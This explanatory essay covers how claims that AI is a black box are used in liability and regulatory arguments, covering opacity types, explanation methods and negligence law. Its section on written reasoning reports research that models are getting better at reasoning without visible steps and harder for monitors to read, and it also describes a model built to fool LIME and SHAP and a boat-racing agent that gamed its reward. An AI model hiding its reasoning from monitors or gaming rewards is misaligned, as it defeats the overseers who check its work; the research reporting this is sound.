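# How claims that AI is a black box are used in liability and regulatory arguments

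## What people mean when they call an AI system a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can observe but whose inner workings they do not know. The phrase comes from engineering, where people often had to judge equipment from the outside. Smith's *Against the Black Box* retells a military case in which a secret, sealed bomb-sight had become defective, and an engineer had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

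People apply the phrase "black box" to AI systems that score loan applicants, read medical scans or sort job applications, often to support a legal conclusion. A company may argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system did. An injured person may argue that a court should not expect proof of what went wrong inside the system. An opacity claim is a statement that nobody can understand an AI system, or that nobody is allowed to examine it, given as a reason for a legal or regulatory result.

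Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about finance and internet companies, did much to popularise the phrase in law and politics. Pasquale, a legal scholar, thought it fitted in two senses. Firms record people in ever finer detail, as an aeroplane's black box records a flight, and people have little idea how the firms use the records. The book describes several ways a firm can hide information. It can put the information behind a lock or a password, rely on a legal duty of confidence such as a bank employee's, or hide it among 30 million pages when an investigator asks for documents. Pasquale called the result opacity, which he defined as "remediable incomprehensibility". "Remediable" suits the book's subject, which was mostly information that somebody had and withheld. The word is less suited to a model that its own developer cannot understand, and much of the later argument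 over AI depends on which of these two situations a speaker means.

Pasquale also gives an early example of an opacity claim used in an argument about regulation. Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US central bank, argued that modern markets are "unredeemably opaque" and that no regulator can get more than a glimpse of how they work. Pasquale observed that if this is true, leaving markets alone looks like the only reasonable policy, but that this policy looks very different if financiers deliberately obscure their dealings to confuse regulators.

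### What a developer knows about a trained model

Older software, including much older AI, ran on rules that people wrote. Suppose a bank starts every loan applicant at 50 points, adds 25 for a steady job, subtracts 15 for each missed payment and refuses anyone below 60. Anyone who has the rule can work out by hand that an applicant with a steady job and two missed payments scores 45 and will be refused.

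Most current AI systems are built using machine learning. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission of England and Wales, explains that the model acquires its rules from data during training. The developer (the organisation that builds the model) makes a loan model roughly as follows. It chooses an outcome to predict, such as whether a borrower will default within two years. It collects records of past borrowers, decides which facts about them to use, labels each record with what the borrower went on to do, and sets some records aside for testing. A training program then repeatedly compares the model's predictions for the remaining records with the recorded outcomes and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the errors. Finally, the developer tests the model on the records it set aside and counts the mistakes. The finished model is a formula containing a great many numbers, which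 no person chose individually.

Although a model learns its parameters from data, people choose nearly everything else about it. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) go through the decisions behind a credit model: which outcome to predict, which data and labels to use, how to treat odd cases, which learning method to use and how far to tune it. A lender that wants few defaults and a lender that wants the most profit will train their models to different targets. Someone at the lender also decides how to use the score, for instance whether to refuse applicants automatically at a 50 per cent predicted risk or send everyone between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer.

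A developer can normally state what its model is for, what data went into it, what the training rewarded and how often the model erred in tests, but it may be unable to explain why a particular applicant's details produced a particular score. The Law Commission describes the "black box" problem as the difficulty that even experts and developers have in knowing why a model gave the output it did. Researchers have methods that can partly explain an output. A developer that cannot explain a score may still be able to answer the other questions fully.

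The organisation that deals with the applicant may know less about the model than the developer. A bank that uses a model in its own decisions is a deployer. It may have bought the model from a vendor, who adapted it from a third company's larger model using data that a fourth prepared. The Law Commission describes similar supply chains for medical software. Such a bank can honestly say that it does not know how the score came about, even if the vendor does.

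### One refused loan

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and inscrutability caused by the scale and complexity of machine learning. Missing records are a fourth form, which comes up in disputes over evidence. A rejected loan applicant might get the same short letter from the bank in all four cases, and would need much more information to find out which one applied.

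The first meaning is secrecy, where the bank or its vendor has the information but withholds it. Selbst and Barocas, who build on Burrell's scheme, point out that this covers two complaints. The applicant may not know that a scoring model exists, which is common where scoring firms serve other businesses and never deal with consumers. Or the applicant knows about the score but cannot learn how the model computes it. Firms justify withholding the information by citing its commercial value and the risk of "gaming", in which applicants who know the criteria manipulate them. Neither reason is specific to AI. The 50-point scorecard above is as opaque to applicants as any neural network if the bank keeps it secret.

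Now suppose the bank hands over the program's source code. Most applicants and most of their lawyers could do nothing with it. Selbst and Barocas add that even some training in programming may not be enough. A paid expert witness, though, could supply the missing knowledge.

Inscrutability is what remains when the applicant has the code, the data, the trained model and a good expert. Selbst and Barocas define it as a situation in which the rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they defy practical inspection. Their test, which they take from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can run the model in their head, that is, work out what output a given input would produce. Four mathematical properties affect how hard that is:

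- In a linear model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes.
- In a monotonic model, raising an input always pushes the output the same way.
- In a continuous model, a small change in the input never makes the output jump.
- The dimensionality of a model is the number of variables it takes in, and people cannot picture more than three at once.

The scorecard is easy to understand in nearly every respect. A missed payment lowers anyone's score by 15 points. A trained model might weigh the same missed payment heavily against someone with a single account, hardly at all against someone with ten, and heavily again if three of the ten are new. A model with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs that could interact in this way, and 19,600 groups of three. Credit is still a fairly mild case of opacity because, as Selbst and Barocas note, experts have usually defined the inputs by hand, so each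 one means something ("length of employment"). A model trained on images may rely on features that people have no name for.

The last possibility is that the evidence no longer exists. The applicant complains after eight months, but the bank replaced the model after five and kept neither the old version nor a log of its inputs and outputs. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists retention and logging among the recurring disputes in AI litigation. It gives the Canadian example of Chinook, an immigration-processing tool whose spreadsheets were routinely deleted each day. The new model is a poor substitute for the old one because, as the paper also explains, nearly identical procedures can produce different systems. This problem has little to do with complexity, since a bank that lost its old scorecard would be in the same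 position.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one form does nothing for another. According to Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, an expert can close a gap in skill, secrecy calls for someone to test the reason for withholding, and real complexity calls for whatever partial disclosure is still possible, such as error rates. When records are missing, an order to disclose comes too late, and only an earlier duty to keep them would have helped.

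### Rules that people can follow and still not make sense of

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refuses people who fill in the form entirely in capital letters, because such people defaulted more often in its data. This answer is complete and the applicant can easily understand it, but they will probably still feel that the bank has explained nothing.

Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people can't identify, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules are plain but which nobody can sensibly explain. As an example of a nonintuitive rule, they quote the law professor Paul Ohm, who predicted that marketers would choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. Machine learning will find many such rules, since people value it partly for finding patterns they would have missed.

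Selbst and Barocas doubt that basing models on causes instead of correlations, as critics often propose, would help much. Mood, sleep and food all affect what people do, so a true causal account of a missed payment could be as strange as any correlation. Intuition can also mislead people into rejecting a valid model because it is unfamiliar, or accepting a false one because it comes with a plausible story.

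An applicant who sees inside the box learns what the rule is, but a court or regulator still has to determine whether the rule is fair, lawful or has any sound basis. Selbst and Barocas would look for the answer in records of which options the developer considered when building the model, which it rejected and why. Because these records concern people's decisions, they can exist even where nobody can follow the model.

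### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that it matters most where no contract between the parties has already allocated the risk. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that harm resulted. The Law Commission explains that, in English law, this last step means showing that the harm would not have happened but for the breach and that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable. In the Commission's medical example, a healthcare provider that uses an AI diagnostic system very likely owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have behaved reasonably and so not breached that duty. It is much less clear what the companies further up the supply chain owe those patients.

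Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. Under product liability, the usual example, the producer of a defective product pays for the injury it causes, however careful the producer was. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal panel, found existing English private law largely able to deal with harm caused by AI without a special liability regime.

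The burden of proof decides which party loses when a fact stays unproven. In a civil case, it normally lies on the claimant, who must show that the claim is more likely true than not. A legislature can change this with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive creates such presumptions for defect and causation in certain cases, according to the law firm Freshfields, and it also treats software as a product.

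Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit, especially in the United States, when one party can make the other hand over documents, answer written questions and produce witnesses for examination. US federal courts consider whether the material is relevant and the request proportionate. A developer that is not a party to the case has stronger protection, as Cen and colleagues point out, which matters when the defendant bought its system from someone else. In the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's tool for predicting how long patients need care, a court had to order the production of internal documents.

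A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only as long as its holder keeps it confidential. A firm that wants to keep this protection therefore has a reason to disclose as little as possible.

### Who makes opacity claims, and what for

Both sides of a dispute make opacity claims, and so do people who want to change the law. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, for example, tell legislators to expect very little from post-hoc explanations, the accounts of an output that a separate method produces afterwards. They would have lawmakers face openly the choice between interpretable models, which a person can follow, and models that may be more accurate. The main uses are these:

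| Who makes the claim | What they assert | Legal question | Result they seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or deployer that someone sues for negligence | Nobody could have predicted the output | Was the harm foreseeable, and did a breach cause it? | No liability |
| Defendant in a product or negligence case | Nobody can show why the system did this | Has the claimant proved a defect and its effect? | The claim fails for lack of proof |
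| Injured claimant | An outsider cannot prove what happened inside | Who bears the burden of proof, and does fault matter? | A presumption in the claimant's favour, or strict liability |
| Party that holds the system | The workings are a trade secret, or too burdensome to produce | Must it hand them over in discovery? | Narrow disclosure, or none |
| Party that replaced the model or kept no logs | The evidence no longer exists | Did it have to keep the evidence? | No order to produce it, and no penalty |
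| Lender, employer or other deployer | The model is too complex to explain | What explanation does it owe the person? | A general description, or none |
| Person whom a public decision affects | The authority cannot give its reasons | May an authority decide in this way? | An end to the decision or to the use of the system |
| Company addressing lawmakers | No one can explain these systems fully | What can a rule demand? | Lighter duties |
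| Critic addressing lawmakers | No one can explain these systems fully | Should the law allow this use at all? | Stricter rules, or interpretable models only |

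## How much of a system's behaviour can be explained

Whether a claim that a system is opaque is true depends on what the person asking wants to know. A bank may be unable to say how a neural network turned 50 facts about an applicant into one score, but still able to check in seconds whether the applicant would have passed with a steady income. Researchers have tried to make systems explainable by building models that people can read, estimating how much each input contributed to an output, looking for input changes that would alter the output, and studying the mechanisms inside trained networks.

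### Models that people can read

Suppose a small credit scorecard starts every applicant at 40 points. A steady income adds 20, a long credit history adds 10, and having both adds a further 20. Approval requires 70 points. The only possible scores are 40 with neither, 50 with a long history alone, 60 with a steady income alone, and 90 with both.

A loan scorecard is an interpretable model because anyone can work out exactly how it turns an applicant's details into a score. But the scorecard doesn't show whether the points are justified. Bonus points for meeting two criteria together might be based on thousands of past loans or on a manager's guess.

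Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should use interpretable models wherever a mistake could do serious harm, instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched a complex model on every input would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and a person who receives one cannot tell whether their own case is among them. In one of Rudin's empirical examples, which used data from Florida, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, doubts that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box and criticises most people who use machine learning for never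 trying to build an interpretable model.

There is evidence of an accuracy gap between neural networks and models with readable rules, but it does not fully support either side. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the others could be treated as outpatients. Neural networks were right more often than any other method the team tried, including one that produced readable rules. Doctors who read the rules found one for sending home patients who also had asthma, a group at high risk. These patients had done well in the records because the hospital gave them more intensive care. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same dangerous pattern without anyone noticing. Its higher accuracy measured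 how well it matched those records, which is a poor guide to what happens once the hospital changes whom it sends home.

Babic and Cohen want lawmakers to choose openly between readable models and more accurate ones, but it is unclear how often the two aims conflict. Freiesleben, Meding and König point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that the same data and development process can yield many models that perform almost equally well. A developer with several such models can pick the most readable one with little or no loss of accuracy, but even that one may be too complex for a person to follow.

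Newer work on neural networks also weakens the idea that better performance always makes a system harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, reported an experiment with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Researchers had once found almost no neurons in its last layer that they could interpret. Cammarata retrained it with the same size and training data, but added design changes that other developers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The network is still much too large for anyone to run in their head, so it would not satisfy Rudin.

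When the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as credit records, a lender can test its claim to need a complex model by training a readable model on the same records and comparing the error rates. A lender that has never done this has no good basis for saying that accuracy requires opacity. The test is of little use for systems that answer questions in ordinary language, because nobody has built one that a person can follow.

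### Dividing a score and changing a decision

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to share the proceeds of a joint venture among partners whose contributions depend on one another. To explain a credit score, the method needs the model, the applicant's data and a baseline for comparison, which can be another applicant or an average. It switches the inputs from the baseline's values to the applicant's, one at a time, in every possible order. An input's share is the average change in the score when that input is switched.

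Suppose that the applicant has neither a steady income nor a long history, and that the baseline is an applicant with both. Their scores are 40 and 90, so there are 50 points to divide. If income comes first, it raises the score from 40 to 60, and history then raises it from 60 to 90. If history comes first, it raises the score from 40 to 50, and income then raises it from 50 to 90. The shares are:

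- Income: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points
- History: (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 points

The shares always add up to the whole gap, which is one reason people like the method.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. The applicant would have scored 60 with only a steady income and 50 with only a long history, and would have failed in either case. The bank would have approved them only if they had both.

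An applicant who received only the Shapley shares might well conclude that income was the main problem, find a steady job, apply again and be refused again. The counterfactual would have prevented this mistake, but it doesn't show that income counts for more than history. Both explanations are correct. Shapley values divide the difference between two scores, while a counterfactual identifies a change that would get the applicant over the threshold.

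Shapley values also depend on choices that the applicant may never hear about. If the same person is compared with someone who has a long history but no steady income, the gap is 10 points, all attributed to history. If the bank keeps the original baseline but explains the decision instead of the score, income and history get half each, because approval requires both. A bank could therefore accurately report from the same scorecard that income mattered most, that it did not matter at all, or that the two mattered equally.

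A model with 50 inputs has more than a quadrillion combinations to try, so software estimates the shares from a sample. It also has to fill in values for the inputs it leaves out, and may query the model about people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history. LIME, another popular attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, records how the model scores them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights suggest which way each input pushes the score for people similar to this applicant. Neither method can establish that an input causes people to default, because both test only how the model responds.

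Software finds a counterfactual for a complex model by searching for a similar input that gets a different decision. Someone must first define "similar", for example by deciding how much extra salary is as large a change as another year of credit history. Several counterfactuals may be equally close, and the bank can choose which to send. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes this as the standard method in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about themselves. It also cites Grote and Paulo's objection that laypeople may lack the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field needed to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly. The applicant misread the 30-point share even though there were only two inputs.

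### Explanations that disagree or mislead

By 2022 researchers had good evidence that post-hoc explanations can be unreliable. Krishna and colleagues compared widely used attribution methods and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most to a given prediction, and sometimes about the direction of a feature's effect. The practitioners they interviewed had no principled way to settle these disagreements.

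Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer could deliberately fool LIME and SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values. Both methods send artificial inputs to a model. The researchers built a system that discriminated by race when an input looked like a real person and applied a rule based on a harmless feature when it looked artificial. Because the explanations relied on the artificial inputs, they pointed mostly to the harmless feature. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that, in a legal dispute, a company explaining its own decision can choose the method, baseline and settings that suit it, and its opponent cannot check the result without access to the model.

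An explanation of an AI system can be uninformative even when nobody has manipulated it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations for neural networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions, because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons it made. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of uncertainty, and testing it against alternatives. An expert witness could do a simple version of this by running the same method on an untrained network. If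 the explanation looks much the same, it reveals little about the trained network.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) treats unstable explanations as an unavoidable result of replacing a complex function with a simpler one. It concludes that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output, and so cannot support a genuine challenge. This criticism is fair for LIME, which fits a simpler formula, but too sweeping for counterfactuals. If software reports that the model would have approved the applicant with both features, anyone who can run the model can check the claim, but the harder problem is that little follows from it even when it is true.

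### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two things a rejected applicant might want. One is recourse, where the applicant accepts the refusal and asks how to qualify next time, a question a counterfactual is well suited to answer. The other is to contest the refusal as a mistake, and the paper finds the popular methods inadequate for that.

The paper judges a bank only by the bank's own aim, which is to lend to people who will repay. Since the bank cannot know in advance who will repay, it accepts anyone whose estimated probability of repayment exceeds a threshold. A refusal can be wrong either because the applicant would have repaid, or because the model places people with the applicant's features below the threshold when their true probability of repayment is above it.

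Suppose a counterfactual shows that a bank that rejected an applicant would have accepted an almost identical one who earned 20 euros more a month. If two people that similar should get the same decision, the bank is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be accepting the higher earner rather than rejecting the lower earner. Similar people should sometimes get different decisions, though, as when one applicant is 18 and the other is 17 and too young to borrow.

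LIME gives an applicant even less basis for a challenge. It might indicate that asking for a larger loan raises the applicant's chances, which looks absurd. If that intuition is right and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's probability estimates near this applicant are wrong, but they may not be wrong by enough to change any decision. The paper proves a similar result for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same decision to people near the applicant. Selbst and Barocas had hoped that people could challenge decisions by comparing explanations with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when an explanation conflicts with a correct intuition, this shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant, not that the decision itself is wrong. Nearly every model has errors somewhere,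 so a bank could admit the error and still uphold the refusal.

They recommend three other kinds of evidence. The simplest is evidence of a factual error, such as a court judgment against someone else with the same name being recorded against the applicant. The applicant needs to see the data the bank used and have the model run again with the correct data. If the result changes, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without questioning the model it relies on. Another kind is a fact the model did not use. A student accused of cheating because of a software result can produce early drafts and handwritten notes, which may outweigh that result even if the software worked as intended.

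The third is disagreement among equally good models. The developer repeats the process that produced its model, varying the choices that could reasonably have gone another way, and counts how many of the resulting models would accept the applicant. If 30 out of 100 accept and 70 refuse, then either 30 or 70 of them are wrong about this person, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. This holds only if the applicant's data are accurate and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. The 30 per cent also applies to a randomly chosen model, not to this particular refusal, which is correct if the 70 models are right. The count does show that the refusal depended heavily on arbitrary choices, which is a reason for a person to review the case.

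A bank can provide all of this evidence even if nobody understands the model. The bank needs the old model, the applicant's data and, for the last kind of evidence, the means to train more models. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law already entitles people to some of this evidence.

### Looking inside neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier layers and passes on a result. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what these neurons compute and how they work together. Researchers study the trained network and records of its activations, which are the values its neurons take as it processes many different inputs. They then describe what parts of the network do, for example that a certain neuron responds to the fronts of cars, or that a group of neurons together detects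 a dog's head.

For years the main obstacle to explaining how networks behave was that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and cars. In 2023, according to Cammarata, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Many researchers concluded that networks mix unrelated concepts together, and that people have to train a second model to separate them before they can study anything.

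Cammarata now thinks this was largely a misreading. Preliminary checks on the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90 per cent of what the essay calls neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons have concise descriptions and behave predictably.

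Other researchers are less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch. It also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are less contradictory than they look. A person can know what every word in a long contract means and still not know what the contract requires. Similarly, a label for each neuron does not explain how millions of them combined to produce one answer, and a court would ask about the answer.

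Some of the largest research teams have lowered their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand fully how networks work. That team now puts more effort into detecting unwanted behaviour and finding the causes of particular incidents, including cyberattacks that AI systems carried out against real targets. Its new tools for this work include a method that turns a language model's activations into ordinary sentences, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The warning about dead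 salmon also applies to this method, because readable sentences are easy to believe.

In late 2026, a developer with full access can often describe individual parts of a language model and can sometimes gather evidence about why it misbehaved on a given occasion, but cannot give a complete account of how the model got from a question to an answer. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, discusses such systems under the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand". That heading would support a developer's refusal to give a full mechanical account, but not a refusal to investigate.

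### Whether written reasoning explains an output

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is itself an output of the model, though it reads like the plain-language record of reasons that deep networks lack. It may omit some of the computation that led to the answer, and it may include reasons that had no effect on the answer.

Most research on the subject concerns monitoring, which is easier than explanation. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how far people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor is useful if a system's written reasoning often reveals misconduct, but an explanation for a rejected applicant has to be right about that applicant. Even for monitoring,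 *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls written reasoning a promising but imperfect tool that developers could easily lose.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling their written reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything in it. That November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined how well models solve problems without writing out any steps, and how well they control the steps they do write. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without visible steps, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could both increase control over the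 written steps. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects more intelligent systems to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

Tests by the British government suggest the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and typically have another AI model monitor an agent by reading its actions and reasoning text. Anthropic has noticed a similar trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

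Developers have some influence over how much of a model's behaviour can be explained. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and also in models without that problem. A developer that skipped such training would have a weaker case for claiming that its model's reasoning was inevitably opaque.

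Vendors may withhold a model's reasoning text from users, which is secrecy regardless of what the text would have revealed. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed vendors' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the raw reasoning and that some Anthropic models left it out by default.

A model's written reasoning is best treated as a claim that still needs checking. If a lender's language model writes that it refused an applicant because of a short credit history, the lender can lengthen the history, keep everything else the same and run the model several times. If the model keeps refusing, the short history cannot have been the whole reason.

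### What people can reasonably demand

The table assumes that the developer cooperates and has kept the model and the data. Without them, most of the answers would be no.

| Demand | Scorecard | Deep network that scores applicants | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates on a defined task | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the results may not carry over to other tasks |
| An exact account of how one output arose | Yes, by hand | No; attribution gives a partial account that depends on the method and baseline | No; written reasoning and internal studies give clues |
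| A change that would have altered the result | Yes | Usually, by search | Often, by changing the input and running the model repeatedly |
| A new result with corrected data | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the answer may vary between runs |
| A comparison with equally good models | Yes, cheaply | Yes, at the cost of retraining | Rarely by retraining, which costs too much; other models can give a rough comparison |
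| Proof that the decision was right | No | No | No |

The last row is the same for all three because no explanation of a model can show whether the applicant would have repaid. A deployer with a deep network or a language model can truthfully claim that the model is inscrutable on the second row. On most of the other rows, it would have to cite cost, secrecy or missing records instead. A court can examine each of those without knowing how a neural network works.

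## Using unpredictability to deny fault

Suppose a chemical plant lets an AI system control its cooling. The system learned the job from years of sensor records, and one night it lets a tank overheat. The fire destroys several houses next door, and their owners sue the plant for negligence. The plant could defend itself as follows:

1. Nobody wrote the rule that let the tank overheat. The system learned it from data.
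2. Nobody can follow everything the system learned, so nobody could have predicted this output.
3. Because nobody could foresee the harm, nobody was careless in failing to prevent it, and nobody intended it.
4. The system is not a legal person and cannot be liable itself, so the neighbours must bear the loss.

A harm can be foreseeable even when the AI output that caused it was unpredictable, and the plant's argument overlooks this. The plant may be right about the output, since the developer of a deep network often cannot say in advance what it will do with an unusual input. But the plant's engineers may have known that a fire can start when cooling fails, even if they had no idea that the system would misread one odd pattern of sensor readings.

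### The case that fault stops working

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its usual name in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*. He started from the idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its manufacturer and operator cannot predict its behaviour even in principle. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm they cause.

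The unpredictability argument is more convincing about a single act than about everything that led up to it. The plant's operator could not control what the system computed that night, but it did control whether to install the system, whether to fit an independent cut-off switch and whether anyone was watching.

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, made a similar argument about American law. Courts usually work out what people intended or expected from their emails and memos, and by questioning them. A trained model offers no such evidence, and its developers' emails may reveal little if they did not know what it would do. Bathaee, a lawyer with a computer science degree, thought this would defeat several kinds of legal test:

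- Some claims require proof that a person wanted a particular result. In a claim of market manipulation, the trader must have meant to influence prices. If a firm tells a learning system only to make money, and the system finds that moving prices is profitable, perhaps nobody at the firm meant to do so.
- Some claims depend on a person's reasons for acting, as in parts of constitutional, securities and competition law. A firm that simply followed an opaque model may not know the reasons.
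- Some intent tests keep claims out of court. A person who accuses the government of denying equal protection has to show that it meant to discriminate.
- In many claims the injury must also be a foreseeable result of what the defendant did, which Bathaee doubted anyone could show if the developers themselves could not foresee the system's solutions.

Bathaee rejected strict liability as a remedy, partly because people cannot take precautions against effects they cannot foresee, and proposed a sliding scale instead. Existing tests would still mostly work where a person makes the decision with some help from AI. Where the system acts alone, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users placed on it and how closely they monitored it.

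A court hearing an ordinary negligence claim against the plant would already consider limits and monitoring, so Bathaee's remedy suggests that black-box AI poses less of a problem for negligence than for intent. The market-manipulation example is harder to resolve because even extreme carelessness does not establish a purpose to manipulate the market.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Negligence usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, but not exactly how it happened. The standard British example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys were playing with one of the lamps when it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned one of them. The House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of a child being burned by a lamp was enough for liability,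 even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

The same reasoning would defeat most of the plant's defence. A fire is an obvious risk of failed cooling, whatever went wrong inside the network. The plant's lawyers would try to describe the harm more narrowly, perhaps as a fire that began because a network mistook a rare combination of humidity and pressure for a broken sensor. Nobody could have foreseen the fire under that description, but the same is true of almost any accident described in enough detail.

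Developers also learn from unexpected behaviour in one another's systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, describes a system that Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, trained to score points in a boat-racing game. The system drove in circles in a harbour instead of finishing the race, because bonuses kept reappearing there, and it hit other boats and caught fire. Nobody had predicted this. But a developer who now rewards a system for points, clicks or energy savings has good reason to expect that it may collect the reward without doing the job, and can test for that.

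Some American lawyers have tried a version of the black-box defence on their own behalf. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court opinions ChatGPT had invented. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers in early cases like this repeatedly told courts they had not known that AI could fabricate information, or had thought it worked like a legal database. The excuse has been much weaker since 2024, when the American Bar Association and several state authorities began telling lawyers to learn what these tools can and cannot do.

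The same paper tries to show that fabrication is foreseeable from the technology itself. It models a chatbot as a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each earlier word gets, and gives it four types of text to choose from: neutral facts, correct law, the lawyer's unusual question and invented law. After two neutral outputs and six correct ones, the model switches to inventing cases. The researchers chose the numbers that represent each type of text, and they call the model an intentional simplification, so it shows that a sudden switch can happen but not when a real chatbot will make one. A judge hardly needs the model to find fabrication foreseeable, because after *Mata* any lawyer who reads the legal news knows that chatbots invent cases.

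Restrepo and colleagues want courts to stop thinking of AI systems as black boxes at all. Their advice is sound for disputes over invented citations, where the court only has to decide whether a careful lawyer would have looked up the cited case. Calling the system unexplainable wrongly suggests that the court must first discover why it invented the citation.

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued more broadly that people can understand a system through its design, purpose, inputs, outputs and results, even if its mechanisms are hard to follow. Whoever puts a system into use has decided that it is fit for that use, and can be asked to justify the decision. Kroll went too far in suggesting that the mechanisms can always be explained, since nobody can say exactly how a large language model reached an answer. But the decision to use the system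 is usually what matters in a negligence claim.

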